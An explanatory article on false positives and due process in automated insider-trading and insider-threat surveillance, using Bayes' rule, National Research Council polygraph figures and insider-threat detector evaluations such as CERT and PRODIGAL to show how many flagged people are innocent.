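# False positives and due process in AI-driven market and insider-threat surveillance

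## How automated surveillance flags people

Banks, stock exchanges, employers and governments use software to search records such as trades, logins, messages and court files for signs of wrongdoing. In financial markets the usual target is insider trading, which is trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty or a rule. British regulators call it insider dealing. Employers and security agencies worry more about insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks, sabotages or spies. When the records fit a suspicious pattern, the software raises an alert, which marks a person, trade or event for review. An alert is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the flagged person may have done nothing wrong.

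Some of this monitoring is compulsory. UK law requires financial firms to detect and report suspicious trading, and the US Department of Defense enrols everyone who holds one of its security clearances in automated record checks. Private employers mostly monitor by choice. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings et al., 2026) lists the employers' reasons as protecting intellectual property, measuring productivity, enforcing workplace policies and meeting legal duties.

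### Four kinds of system, and language models

The simplest design is a fixed rule. For example, a trader buys shares in a company two days before a bidder announces a takeover and the price jumps. The software raises an alert because the purchase fell within a set period before a large price move. According to *Market Watch 79* (2024), a newsletter from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), insider-dealing models often use the release of price-sensitive news, a significant price move, or both. Somebody has to choose the length of the period and the size of the price move. In *Market Watch 69* (2022), the FCA criticised a few firms that checked only the 24 hours before an announcement, although inside information may exist for much longer. It also criticised firms that applied one price threshold, the size of move that triggers an alert, to every instrument from government bonds to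 the shares of small companies. A single threshold will be too high for some instruments and too low for others.

Rules can also fail without anyone noticing. *Market Watch 79* describes a firm that bought a system whose insider-dealing rule needed both a price move and a news story to raise an alert. The news feed was off, so the rule raised no alerts for more than three years, until the FCA asked about a suspicious trade. At another firm, a coding mistake hid some trades in rarely traded bonds, but staff believed the rule worked because the alerts it did raise were good.

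An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a person or group and raises an alert on departures from it, rather than checking against a list of forbidden patterns. *A machine learning approach to support decision in insider trading detection* (Mazzarisi, Ravagnani and colleagues, 2022) applies clustering, which sorts similar cases into groups, to trading around events such as takeover bids. It compares each investor's trades with their own past trading and with what similar investors are doing at the time. Someone who has bought small lots of bank shares for years and then puts a large sum into a takeover target the week before the bid would stand out on both counts. France's markets regulator, the AMF, also uses clustering, and reports that machine learning halved the number of alerts while finding anomalies that older algorithms missed. The reduction is a clear gain only if the discarded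 alerts included no offenders, and the AMF gives no figure for that. Germany's regulator, BaFin, added AI to its alert system in 2024, and its president called the results more accurate, according to *German financial watchdog* (Sims, 2025).

Classifiers learn from past cases that people have labelled. ION, a software vendor, describes one built from about 360,000 market-abuse alarms that a large European bank's system generated in a year. Compliance officers had closed nearly all of them. Of 68,719 insider-trading alarms, they reported 277 to regulators, or 0.4%. The classifier, a random forest (many decision trees whose votes the program combines), learned to predict which alarms an officer would report. It cut a month's load from 30,000 alarms to about 2,600, but it also closed some 10 or 11 that officers would have reported, about one in twenty of the roughly 200 the bank reported each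 month. A weakness of the design is that the labels record what officers decided and are not reliable evidence of who really offended. If officers habitually closed a certain kind of case, the classifier will learn to close it too.

Some systems flag people by matching them against records from courts, police and lenders instead of analyzing their trades or logins. The main example is continuous vetting, the automated, ongoing checking of people who hold US security clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs it for the Department of Defense, says in *Continuous Vetting* that the checks draw on criminal, terrorism and financial databases and on public records. An arrest or a foreclosure can produce an alert. On 31 July 2021 the system found a fugitive warrant for attempted murder and felony assault, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel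 Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) reports that officials would have learned of the warrant five and a half years later under the old schedule of reviews every five to ten years.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, now work alongside all of these methods. Older message surveillance searched for listed words, but a language model can process a whole conversation before raising an alert and write out the reasons for it, according to the vendor Global Relay in *AI in Surveillance*. Global Relay also cites a 2026 survey in which around 70% of firms were piloting or deploying AI for surveillance and none thought it ready to be fully embedded. Deutsche Bank is developing a model with Google Cloud to find anomalies in orders, trades and market moves, according to Bloomberg's *Deutsche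 Bank, Goldman Look to AI to Flag Trader Misconduct* (2026). Microsoft's workplace version ranks alerts and writes summaries that include the person's role, last working day and earlier alerts (MSlotwinski, *Introducing a faster, more intelligent, end-to-end insider risk investigation experience*, 2026). Those earlier alerts may have been mistaken, and a reviewer reading a fluent summary could easily take them for evidence.

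### One alert, from score to appeal

In a fictional example based on the workflow in Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management*, Maya Ortiz is an engineer at a chip designer that uses Purview Insider Risk Management. When she resigns, the personnel system notifies the software, which places her under a policy on data theft by departing staff and starts scoring her activity. Under other policies, a demotion or poor performance review can also trigger scoring, although Microsoft acknowledges that most people do not respond maliciously to such events.

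Maya copies 400 project files to a USB drive, and her employer's insider-risk software gives the activity a risk score. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities* explains that the score depends on factors including the type, number and frequency of activities and the user's history. The software converts the score into low, medium or high severity. Maya's alert is rated high, with a note that the copying is unusual for her.

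An analyst then triages the alert, which is the first human review. The analyst sees a pseudonym by default and either confirms the alert or dismisses it. One standard reason for dismissal is that the activity is expected for this user. Analysts can dismiss up to 400 alerts at a time, and the software deletes unreviewed alerts after 120 days, so an alert can disappear without anyone having cleared the person.

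The analyst confirms Maya's alert and opens a case. Investigators now have copies of the files and emails connected with the alert, along with visual captures of her activity if the employer has turned that feature on. Microsoft's *Take action on insider risk management cases* describes an automated message that tells the user's manager about an alert, so a manager may know before the employee does. It also describes a template for a reminder email to the employee, which Microsoft recommends because most actions that set off alerts are accidental.

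Maya's employer sends no reminder, so she first learns of the alert the following Tuesday, when the personnel department calls her in and suspends her. Suspension is an adverse action, a step that harms the flagged person, as are dismissal, loss of a clearance and closure of an account. The investigators close the case as a confirmed policy violation, and the company dismisses Maya before her notice runs out. She appeals under the company's disciplinary procedure. A manager from another division hears the appeal and telephones Maya's team leader, a call that would have taken five minutes at triage. The team leader had asked Maya to copy the archive for her successor, and the company withdraws the dismissal.

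A person flagged at a bank may hear nothing for much longer. A UK firm that reasonably suspects market abuse must send the FCA a suspicious transaction and order report without delay, sometimes before finishing its own investigation, and must take care not to let the subject find out. The secrecy has a purpose, since some of these reports lead to offenders. Stephenson Harwood's *Market abuse in focus* describes the case of a Mr Gerrity, who traded ahead of announcements about oil and gas exploration. The FCA first noticed some of his trades through such reports, and its own surveillance then found more across accounts at several brokers.

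Clearance holders often find out that they have been flagged when their security office asks for an explanation or documents about a debt or criminal charge, according to the National Security Law Firm, which represents them. Others find an entry themselves. A reader quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Rap Back Notification in DISS and Your Clearance* (2026) found a "rap back investigation" in the clearance records system, feared it was a red flag, and got no help from DCSA. Rap Back is an FBI service that notifies agencies when an enrolled person is arrested or has new fingerprints on file. Enrolment is routine, so the entry did not necessarily mean an arrest. *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee* describes an alert as an unvalidated hit and a suspension as interim, with a hearing only after a final adverse decision. Alerts can harm employees before that point. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors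 Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports a contractor's complaint that unresolved alerts have delayed employees' moves into new positions.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose that an employer watches 1,000 people, of whom 10 really are stealing data. The figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent people | 99 | 891 | 990 |
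| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Suppose a system monitors 1,000 people, 10 of whom are real offenders. The base rate, the share of offenders in the monitored population, is 1%. If the system flags 8 of the 10 offenders, its sensitivity is 80%. If it also flags 99 of the 990 innocent people, its false positive rate is 10%, and each of those 99 is a false positive. Precision is the share of flagged people who are offenders, here 8 of 107, or about 7.5%. The false positive index is the number of false positives per offender caught, here about 12. Real base rates are usually far lower than 1%, which makes precision worse.

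The financial industry often uses "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that turn out to be innocent. Compliance staff interviewed for A-Team Insight reported rates above 90% in this sense for message surveillance. In the table that share is 99 of 107, or 92.5%, for a system whose false positive rate in the statistical sense is 10%. Anyone comparing two products has to check which figure the seller is quoting.

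Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more offenders. If the employer raised it until the system flagged 5 offenders and 20 innocent people, precision would rise to 20%, but sensitivity would fall to 50%. Microsoft gives its customers a slider for alert volume and warns that asking for more alerts may produce more false positives.

Precision is much easier to measure than sensitivity. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports 80.1% precision for a language-model system that detects cyberattacks, based on 1,088 alerts graded by customers at 208 organisations. Customers can grade only the alerts they receive, so their grades don't show how many attacks the system missed. The figure also concerns hackers, so it does not carry over to a search for disloyal staff.

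### Two ways for an alert to be wrong

Some alerts are factually wrong. A warrant may belong to another person with the same name, or a debt may have been paid years ago without the lender updating its file. DCSA therefore first checks whether an alert is valid. A hijacked account produces the same kind of error, because the attacker's login appears in the records under the employee's name. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten language models on the records of a simulated company in which an attacker phones an employee and then logs in to that employee's account. The better models cleared the employee, while the weaker ones detected the attack but blamed the employee for it.

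Other alerts are factually accurate but flag an innocent person. Maya did copy 400 files. An accountant may log in at two in the morning during the week of a filing deadline, and an investor who is buying a house may sell all her shares the day before a profit warning. In the Security Copilot study, some of the false alerts came from administrators whose ordinary work resembled the stages of an attack.

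The two errors need different remedies. Better data will expose the wrong warrant, but only context will clear Maya, and the flagged person or a colleague often has that context. A reviewer who checks only whether the event took place will catch mistaken identities but wrongly confirm every innocent coincidence. Reviewers can also close alerts too quickly. The FCA warns that the lack of an obvious link between a client and the source of the inside information is not enough by itself to close an alert.

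Gelman and colleagues count unintentional insiders as the largest group of insider threats, most of them people who made a mistake. Flagging an employee who emailed a customer list to the wrong address is a false positive if the system is meant to detect theft, but correct if it is meant to detect any leak. The operator therefore has to decide what the system is meant to detect before counting its errors.

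### What due process means

Due process is the set of fair steps that should come before someone in authority seriously harms a person. According to the National Constitution Center, an American museum and educational body, US courts require government to provide at least notice, an opportunity to be heard, and an impartial tribunal. For a flagged person, the full set of steps is notice of the accusation, access to the evidence, a chance to answer, an impartial decision, and an appeal.

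In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process binds only governments. According to the reference article *State Action Doctrine*, the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery is the only part of the Constitution that also binds private organisations. Private employers answer instead to their contracts, employment law and data law. Gelman and colleagues call the American rules a patchwork and group the workplace privacy laws of 28 states under a few themes: access to personal accounts, protection of employees' data, notice of digital monitoring, biometric data and the tracking of personal vehicles. These laws limit the collection of information but don't give employees a right to answer an alert. The French data regulator fined Amazon's logistics company €32 million under European data law, but that case too was about the monitoring itself, which tracked warehouse workers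 through their handheld scanners. Maya could appeal because her employer's disciplinary procedure allowed it. In most of the United States, a company without such a procedure could have ended the matter at the first meeting.

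## Working out how many flagged people are innocent

Before buying any software, Maya's employer could have estimated how many of the people the software would flag would be innocent. The calculation needs only the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate. A vendor can offer figures for the last two, but only a field trial will show whether they hold for a particular workforce. The buyer has to estimate the base rate, which usually has the largest effect on the result.

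### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which here compare the number of offenders with the number of innocent people. If 10 of 1,000 employees are stealing data, the odds that any one of them is a thief are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. These are the prior odds, the odds before an alert. The rule is:

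odds after an alert = prior odds × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the system flags an offender than an innocent person. The imaginary employer's system flagged 80% of the thieves and 10% of everyone else, so its likelihood ratio was 8. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 99 by 8 gives 8 to 99, which matches the 8 thieves and 99 innocent people in the earlier table. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which here is 8 ÷ 107, or about 7.5%.

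With this rule a buyer can see that a "99% accurate" tool can still flag mostly innocent people. Siva Kumar (2015), in *Suppressing false alerts in data security*, gives the example of a drugstore malaria test that is right 99% of the time, in a population where one person in 10,000 is infected. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by the likelihood ratio of 99 gives odds of about 1 to 101, so someone who tests positive has less than a 1% chance of having malaria.

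### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Research on the polygraph, or lie detector, gives a fuller example. A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, asked the National Research Council, which gives the government scientific advice, whether polygraphs could pick out disloyal employees. The council published its answer in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The report's arithmetic holds for any detector that compares a score with a threshold, including software.

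The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen spy scores higher than a randomly chosen loyal employee, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The committee chose 0.90 as a generous figure and thought real polygraph screening was highly unlikely to reach it. In the table below, the numbers of people who fail come from the National Research Council, and the other columns are calculated from them.

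| Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Likelihood ratio | Precision | Innocent people per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 5 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 5 of 10 | 340 of 9,990 | 15 | 1.4% | 68 |
| 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 51 | 4.9% | 20 |

With the threshold set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,606 people fail the test, and about one in 200 of them is a spy. The prior odds that an employee is a spy are 1 to 999. The test flags 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees, a likelihood ratio of 5, so failing raises the odds to 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200. A much stricter threshold cuts the failures to 41, but 95% of the people who fail are still innocent, and 8 of the 10 spies pass.

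At this base rate, a failed test would mean even odds of guilt only if the likelihood ratio were about 1,000. A detector that caught 8 of the 10 spies would reach that ratio only if it flagged no more than 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees, a false positive rate of 0.08%. To be 90% sure of guilt from the alert alone, an employer would need a ratio of about 9,000, which would mean roughly one mistaken alert in the whole workforce.

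"Accuracy", the share of correct results that sellers like to quote, hides all this. The strictest test in the table is right about 99.5% of the time but misses most of the spies. A manager who declared everybody loyal without testing anyone would be right 99.9% of the time.

A buyer can also calculate an upper limit on precision without any figures from the vendor. No detector can flag more offenders than there are, so precision cannot exceed the number of offenders divided by the number of people flagged. If a system flags 300 of 10,000 employees and the employer is right that at most 10 are stealing, at least 290 of the 300 are innocent.

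The share of people flagged also helps estimate a test's sensitivity. When offenders are rare, nearly all alerts are false, so this share is close to the false positive rate. The Department of Defense reported that 290 of 8,784 people, about 3%, had shown significant responses or disclosed substantive information in its counterintelligence polygraphs. The National Research Council calculated that a test with so few positives would catch 48% of major violators if its accuracy index were 0.90, 25% if it were 0.80, and 14% if it were 0.70.

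### Why the base rate matters most

The false positive index, in the last column of the table, is the inverse of the odds after an alert, so odds of 1 to 200 give an index of 200. Precision is 1 ÷ (1 + index). The figures below are selected from an appendix by the National Research Council. The appendix's 208 corresponds to the 200 above, which is based on a rounded false positive rate.

| Base rate | Index 0.90, catches 80% | Index 0.90, catches 20% | Index 0.60, catches 80% |
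|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 20 | 741 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 2.0 | 73 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 0.18 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Improving the test from barely better than guessing (0.60) to very good (0.90) divides the number of innocent people flagged per offender caught by about three and a half. Moving the threshold so that the better test catches 20% of offenders instead of 80% divides it by ten. Moving from a workforce with one offender in 1,000 to a group in which half are guilty divides it by about a thousand. Accuracy and threshold affect this ratio only through the likelihood ratio, which ranges from about 1.3 to 50 in this table, while the prior odds vary far more.

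Nobody knows the base rate. The National Research Council could only set rough bounds, and noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. If there were really ten, the base rate would be 1 in 10,000, and the more sensitive test in the spy example would flag 2,000 innocent agents for each spy it caught. A sensible buyer calculates precision using the highest believable base rate. If precision is poor even then, a better estimate of the base rate will not make the system acceptable.

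The base rate also depends on what counts as an offence. In DOE's polygraph programme, 85 of the first 2,000 people tested showed significant responses and needed further testing. The department cleared all 85 after they admitted minor infractions, such as "pillow talk" (telling a partner something classified). If the target was espionage, all 85 were false positives, unless someone had concealed an offence. DOE's examiners counted such admissions as successes. The National Research Council pointed out that the admissions proved little without a comparison group. Many people had told its committee that almost everyone with a clearance had committed some minor infraction, so the same interrogation might have drawn similar admissions from employees who had passed.

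The same mistake is easy to make with software. An investigator who searches a flagged employee's laptop for long enough will probably find some breach of policy, and may then record the alert as correct. To learn whether the alert meant anything, the employer would have to search the laptops of some unflagged employees just as thoroughly.

Tests are much more precise among people who are already suspected for other reasons. The National Research Council applied the spy test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Of the 4,800 who fail, 4,000 are guilty, so precision is 83%. The likelihood ratio is still 5, but the prior odds are now even. A weaker test, with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half the guilty, would have a precision of 81% among such suspects but 0.4% in a workforce with one offender in 1,000.

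A vendor's test results can overstate the precision a customer will get. If half the files in the vendor's trial were real thefts, a detector with a likelihood ratio of 5 would have a precision of 83% in the trial but 0.5% in the customer's offices. The customer should ask for sensitivity and the false positive rate separately and recalculate precision with its own base rate.

A weak detector is more useful when there are few suspects. Suppose a confidential document has leaked and only 20 people had opened it. If the leaker must be one of them, the prior odds for each are 1 to 19, and an alert with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the probability to about 21%. That is far from proof, but it is a reasonable place to start. The same alert about an employee picked from the whole company would justify very little.

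### What a second check adds

Failing the more sensitive polygraph in the spy example raises the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200, so an employer needs more evidence before acting. In the odds form, the odds after the first check become the prior odds for the second, and are multiplied by the second check's likelihood ratio. Suppose the 1,606 people who failed take another test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first. About 6 spies and 256 innocent people fail both, so the odds that someone in this group is a spy are about 1 to 40. After a third such test, about 5 spies and 41 innocent people remain, and after a fourth, 4 spies and 7 innocent people. Precision has risen to 38%, but six of the ten spies have passed at least one test, and an employer that drops its inquiries after any pass would miss them.

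One good second check does more than several poor ones. Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a biopsy. If, hypothetically, a careful investigation confirmed 90% of real spies and wrongly confirmed 1% of innocent people, its likelihood ratio would be 90, and the 1,606 people who failed the polygraph would be reduced to about 7 spies and 16 innocent people. The National Research Council found no follow-up test more accurate than the polygraph. It therefore advised agencies that insisted on polygraph screening to use a failed test only to start a detailed investigation, never as the basis for a personnel decision.

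All of this arithmetic assumes that the checks are independent. Loyal employees may fail a polygraph because the test frightens them, and it will probably frighten them again the second time. If 80% of the innocent people who failed the first test also fail the second, along with 90% of the spies, the second test has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The people who fail both tests include 7 spies among nearly 1,300, so precision rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%.

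The same innocent behaviour can mislead two programs that read the same log. When Maya copied 400 files, a rule about USB drives and an anomaly detector for unusual volumes would both have responded. The two alerts don't corroborate each other, because an innocent handover sets off both about as reliably as a theft does. A language model's summary of the alerts adds no evidence either, since it rests on the same log. The call to her team leader was an independent check because the team leader knew something that was not in the log.

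A human reviewer can also lose independence by seeing an earlier reviewer's conclusion. The National Research Council warned that polygraph examiners who saw a colleague's result before judging a chart would agree with each other more often but would probably be less accurate. A second analyst should therefore form a view of the evidence before seeing what the first one decided.

Many surveillance systems combine checks in the opposite way, raising an alert if any one of several rules fires. This catches more offenders but also flags many more innocent people. If the employer in the spy example investigated anyone who failed either of two independent polygraphs, it would find 9 or 10 of the 10 spies, but it would also flag about 2,900 loyal employees, compared with 1,598 using one polygraph. Each extra rule that can raise an alert by itself similarly adds false positives.

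### The case for screening anyway

Supporters of polygraph screening dispute the accuracy figures, and also argue that screening is useful even if those figures are right. The American Polygraph Association, the largest association of US polygraph examiners, cites 80 research projects that it says show accuracy of 80% to 98%, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. Most of those projects concerned specific events rather than screening. Even if the best figure held in screening, with 98% of spies and 2% of loyal employees failing, the likelihood ratio would be 49. In a workforce with one spy in 1,000, about 20 innocent people would fail for each spy.

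The argument that polygraphs are useful is stronger. People who expect a polygraph may decide not to spy, or may never apply for the job. The National Research Council heard that John Walker, a retired naval officer who pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union, had been told by his handlers to refuse any promotion that required a polygraph. Examinees also confess. The Department of Defense reported that polygraph sessions had produced significant information that security staff had missed when they interviewed and investigated the same people. Officials at several agencies told the council's committee that the polygraph exposed more disqualifying conduct than background checks did.

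The National Research Council accepted that screening probably has some of these effects, but said they come from what people believe about the machine and so are not evidence that it works. In one experiment, researchers tipped students off about how to answer a classroom test, then questioned them after they took it. Of the students, 13 of 20 admitted they had been tipped off while wired to a dummy machine that they believed was a lie detector, compared with 1 of 20 without the machine. The committee had no evidence that a real polygraph draws more confessions than a dummy.

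Deterrence also does harm. Good employees may leave, or never apply, for fear of failing a test they should have passed. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which in practice suspended the officers involved, some for years. The committee worried most about misplaced confidence among security officials, many of whom believed that a pass cleared an employee. Its chair, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, said in the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) that "National security is too important to be left to such a blunt instrument." A pass only slightly lowers the chance that an employee is a spy. Under the strictest threshold in the table, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or about 1 in 1,245, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test.

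The committee's answer seems right for detection, but it does not refute the case for monitoring as a deterrent, for which the committee found little direct evidence either way. Telling staff that their employer monitors file transfers may deter theft even if the monitoring is poor. Deterrence justifies announcing the monitoring and doing some of it, but it is no reason to treat an alert as evidence against a particular person.

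### What the Department of Energy did

DOE began polygraph screening in March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from its laboratories. The first round covered about 800 people in high-risk programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress then ordered the department to extend the programme to 13,000 employees, and widened it again the following year. Scientists at the laboratories objected that the method had no sound basis. In 2001 Congress told DOE to design a new programme that considered the review then under way.

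In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed to keep polygraph screening, arguing that DOE already used the results only to prompt further investigation. Senators of both parties objected. That September Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow told Congress that he had recommended cutting the number of employees subject to testing from potentially well over 20,000 to about 4,500. The final rule, in October 2006, ended screening without a specific cause, and DOE expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–2007. The rule also barred adverse decisions about access to information or programmes based solely on a polygraph result, and required DOE to make video and audio recordings of every examination.

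Five things counted as a cause under the 2006 rule:

- a counterintelligence evaluation suggesting that the person might have, for example, secret foreign contacts
- an assignment involving another agency that required a polygraph
- a request from an agency to which the employee was moving
- random selection for a counterintelligence evaluation
- an investigation of a specific incident

Bayes' rule supports the first and the last, because both start from evidence that raises the prior odds. Neither a transfer to another agency nor random selection is evidence of guilt, so a failed test in those cases is as likely to be false as it was under the old programme. Random tests can be defended only as a deterrent, which is how McSlarrow defended them, citing the committee's view that unpredictable testing probably deters better than testing at fixed intervals.

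Testing fewer people still prevented many false positives. At the more sensitive threshold in the spy example, testing 20,000 loyal employees would produce about 3,200 false positives, compared with 360 from testing 2,250. The protection against decisions based on a polygraph alone was less of a change, since an earlier DOE regulation, which the National Research Council quoted in 2003, already included such a protection.

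### Polygraphs at the Pentagon

The Department of Defense, by contrast, increased its counterintelligence screening polygraphs in 2008 and hired outside contractors to conduct them for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the summer of 2026, investigators gave polygraphs to several dozen people, including some of the country's highest-ranking officers, to find out who had told journalists about US weapons stockpiles, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026). Officials told CBS that such tests are often routine for senior staff but that testing this many people was extremely rare. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the August tests covered about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which supports the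 country's most senior military officers.

This investigation concerned a particular leak, so it is not evidence that routine screening has grown. It was also a better use of the polygraph than screening, because few people had access to the figures and the prior odds of guilt for each of them were much higher than for an ordinary employee. If exactly one of 50 people was the leaker, a failed test with a likelihood ratio of 5 would mean a 9% chance of guilt. But the questions also covered other national security matters, and one of the CBS sources described a concern that somebody might be working for a foreign intelligence service. Failing one of those broader questions would mean far less, because the prior odds of espionage are very low. O'Neill (2026) calls the tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, drawing on a 27-year CIA career.

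Two of the sources told CBS News that nobody had failed the questions about leaking. With the more sensitive threshold in the spy example, 16% of innocent people fail, so the chance that 36 innocent people would all pass is about 1 in 500. The examiners may have used a lenient threshold, settled doubtful charts by retesting, or had a much more accurate test than the research supports. With a threshold as lenient as the one that catches 2 spies in 10, all 36 would pass about 87% of the time if none of them was the leaker, and about 70% of the time if one was.

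## Testing an insider-threat detector before relying on it

Bayes' rule is useful only if the sensitivity and false positive rate are accurate. Both are hard to measure for workplace detectors because employers seldom know which staff are offenders. Testers work around this problem by simulating a workforce, adding staged attacks to real records, or asking security analysts to judge live alerts.

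### How the detectors work

The most common workplace detector is an anomaly detector that keeps a profile of each user. One example is CITD (Corporate Insider Threat Detection), which a team at Oxford University built with British government support. As Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Insider-threat detection*, the program matches each entry in the logs of email, file access, USB drives and logins to an employee. CITD keeps one profile of each employee's own activity and another of everybody in the same role. Each day it calculates simple measures called features, such as the number of emails sent or of files opened for the first time. It then groups related features, so that unusual file activity and unusual network use together count as possible data theft.

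CITD spends its first weeks learning what is normal, then measures how many standard deviations each new day is from that norm. A standard deviation is a unit based on how much the person's days usually vary. Suppose an accountant opens 20 new files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5. A day with 28 new files is 1.6 standard deviations above average and produces a medium-severity alert, while a day with 40 is 4 above and produces a high-severity alert, because the boundary between the two levels is 3. The real program tracks several features at once and compresses them into a few combined measures before calculating the distance.

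Two other layers work alongside this one. One uses fixed rules to catch events such as the same username logging in from two distant places at once. The final layer checks for anything unusual in the alerts themselves, because someone who triggers several small alerts in a few days may deserve more attention than someone who triggers one large one.

How well a detector works depends heavily on the norm it uses. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues compared each employee's day with that person's other days, with everyone else's activity on the same day, and with the person's work group. Comparison with the person's other days worked best, since it doesn't flag people merely for having a busy job. But it can miss an insider who steals a little every day, because the stealing becomes part of that person's norm.

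### Synthetic data

The best-known test data come from CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University. *Bridging the Gap*, by Glasser and Lindauer, describes how they made the data with software that simulated a large organisation's computer logs over 500 days. The simulated employees had managers, friends, personalities and a level of job satisfaction. Glasser and Lindauer then added a few insider threats, with advice from counter-intelligence experts. In one scenario, an employee whose team has had layoffs grows unhappy and less punctual, then uploads company documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

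With synthetic data, the makers know who the offenders are, nobody's privacy is at stake, and researchers anywhere can test their detectors on the same records. These tests can confirm that a detector does what its designers intended, such as finding the 0.1% of users who use USB drives most, but they cannot show that heavy USB users are more likely to be thieves. If a detector does well on the CERT data by flagging unpunctual staff, its performance only reflects an assumption that the makers put into the data.

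Glasser and Lindauer acknowledged that most of the settings for their synthetic data were "largely ad hoc" because they had no comparable real data. Their data was far cleaner than the real logs that the research programme later used. In the Oxford team's tests, a boundary of three standard deviations kept alerts to a manageable number on synthetic data. The same boundary produced far more alerts on real data because employees strayed from their norms much more often. A false positive rate measured on synthetic data is therefore likely to underestimate the rate in a real office.

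### Staged attacks in real logs

A harder test hides invented attacks among the records of real employees. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a large test of this kind, for which the contractor SAIC and four universities built a detection system called PRODIGAL. A commercial monitoring program recorded roughly 1,000 actions per day from each of about 5,500 employees at one company. A separate red team (people who play the attackers) wrote scenarios based on known cases and added the invented actions to real employees' logs. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues describe this method in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. In the main scenario, three colleagues agreed over email and instant messages to steal technical files and start a rival company. PRODIGAL's builders received the answers only after producing their results.

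Because the background activity is real, the false alerts come from real people's habits. But the researchers treated every real employee as innocent, so any alert on an actual thief among the 5,500 would have counted as a false positive. The test also measures sensitivity only to attacks that the red team thought of. Their scenarios involved a lot of copying to removable drives and hardly any web activity, so a detector that looked for such copying did well, while a detector of unusual web use did no better than chance.

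A poorly designed test can make a weak detector look accurate. *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools*, by Greitzer and Ferryman, describes a program that inferred personality from word use. To test it, researchers took the emails of 167 people and added writing by six notorious figures, including the CIA officer and spy Aldrich Ames, the eighteenth-century traitor Benedict Arnold, and Adolf Hitler. Those six received the six highest scores for neuroticism. Any difference between their writing and the emails could explain the result, and Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge differences in format, culture and era.

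PRODIGAL's headline result was a lift of 20 to 30. Lift is a detector's precision divided by the precision of picking at random, which is simply the base rate. To recover the precision, multiply the two:

precision = lift × base rate

In *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities*, Young, Goldberg and colleagues report lifts in this range for a detector whose 100 highest-ranked entries included five staged ones. That is a precision of 5%, in data where staged insiders made up about 0.2% of users. Greitzer and Ferryman assume that real persons of interest are much rarer, between 0.01% and 0.05% of a workforce. The table shows what the same lifts would mean at those rates.

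| Base rate | Precision at a lift of 20 | Precision at a lift of 30 | Innocent people flagged per offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (PRODIGAL's data) | 4% | 6% | 16 to 24 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1% | 1.5% | 66 to 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 332 to 499 |

Precision is the lift multiplied by the base rate, and both must use the same unit. Staged insiders were 0.2% of PRODIGAL's users but only 0.08% of its user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day), because most of them misbehaved on only a few days. A lift of 30 means a precision of 6% in a ranking of people but 2.4% in a ranking of user-days. Senator and colleagues also report a lift of 65 for the top 50 user-days, which is a precision of about 5%, lower than a lift of 30 gives in a ranking of people.

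A detector with a high accuracy index can have the same problem. The best detector on the October 2012 data had an index of 0.981, but it ranked the six staged insiders 30th, 90th, 100th, 138th, 166th and 228th among the 5,500 employees. To catch all six, the company would have had to investigate 228 people, 222 of them innocent. PRODIGAL's detector for people who recruit colleagues to steal company secrets was much more precise at the top of its list. In September, 9 of its 50 highest-ranked user-days were staged (18%), compared with 48 of its top 5,000 (about 1%).

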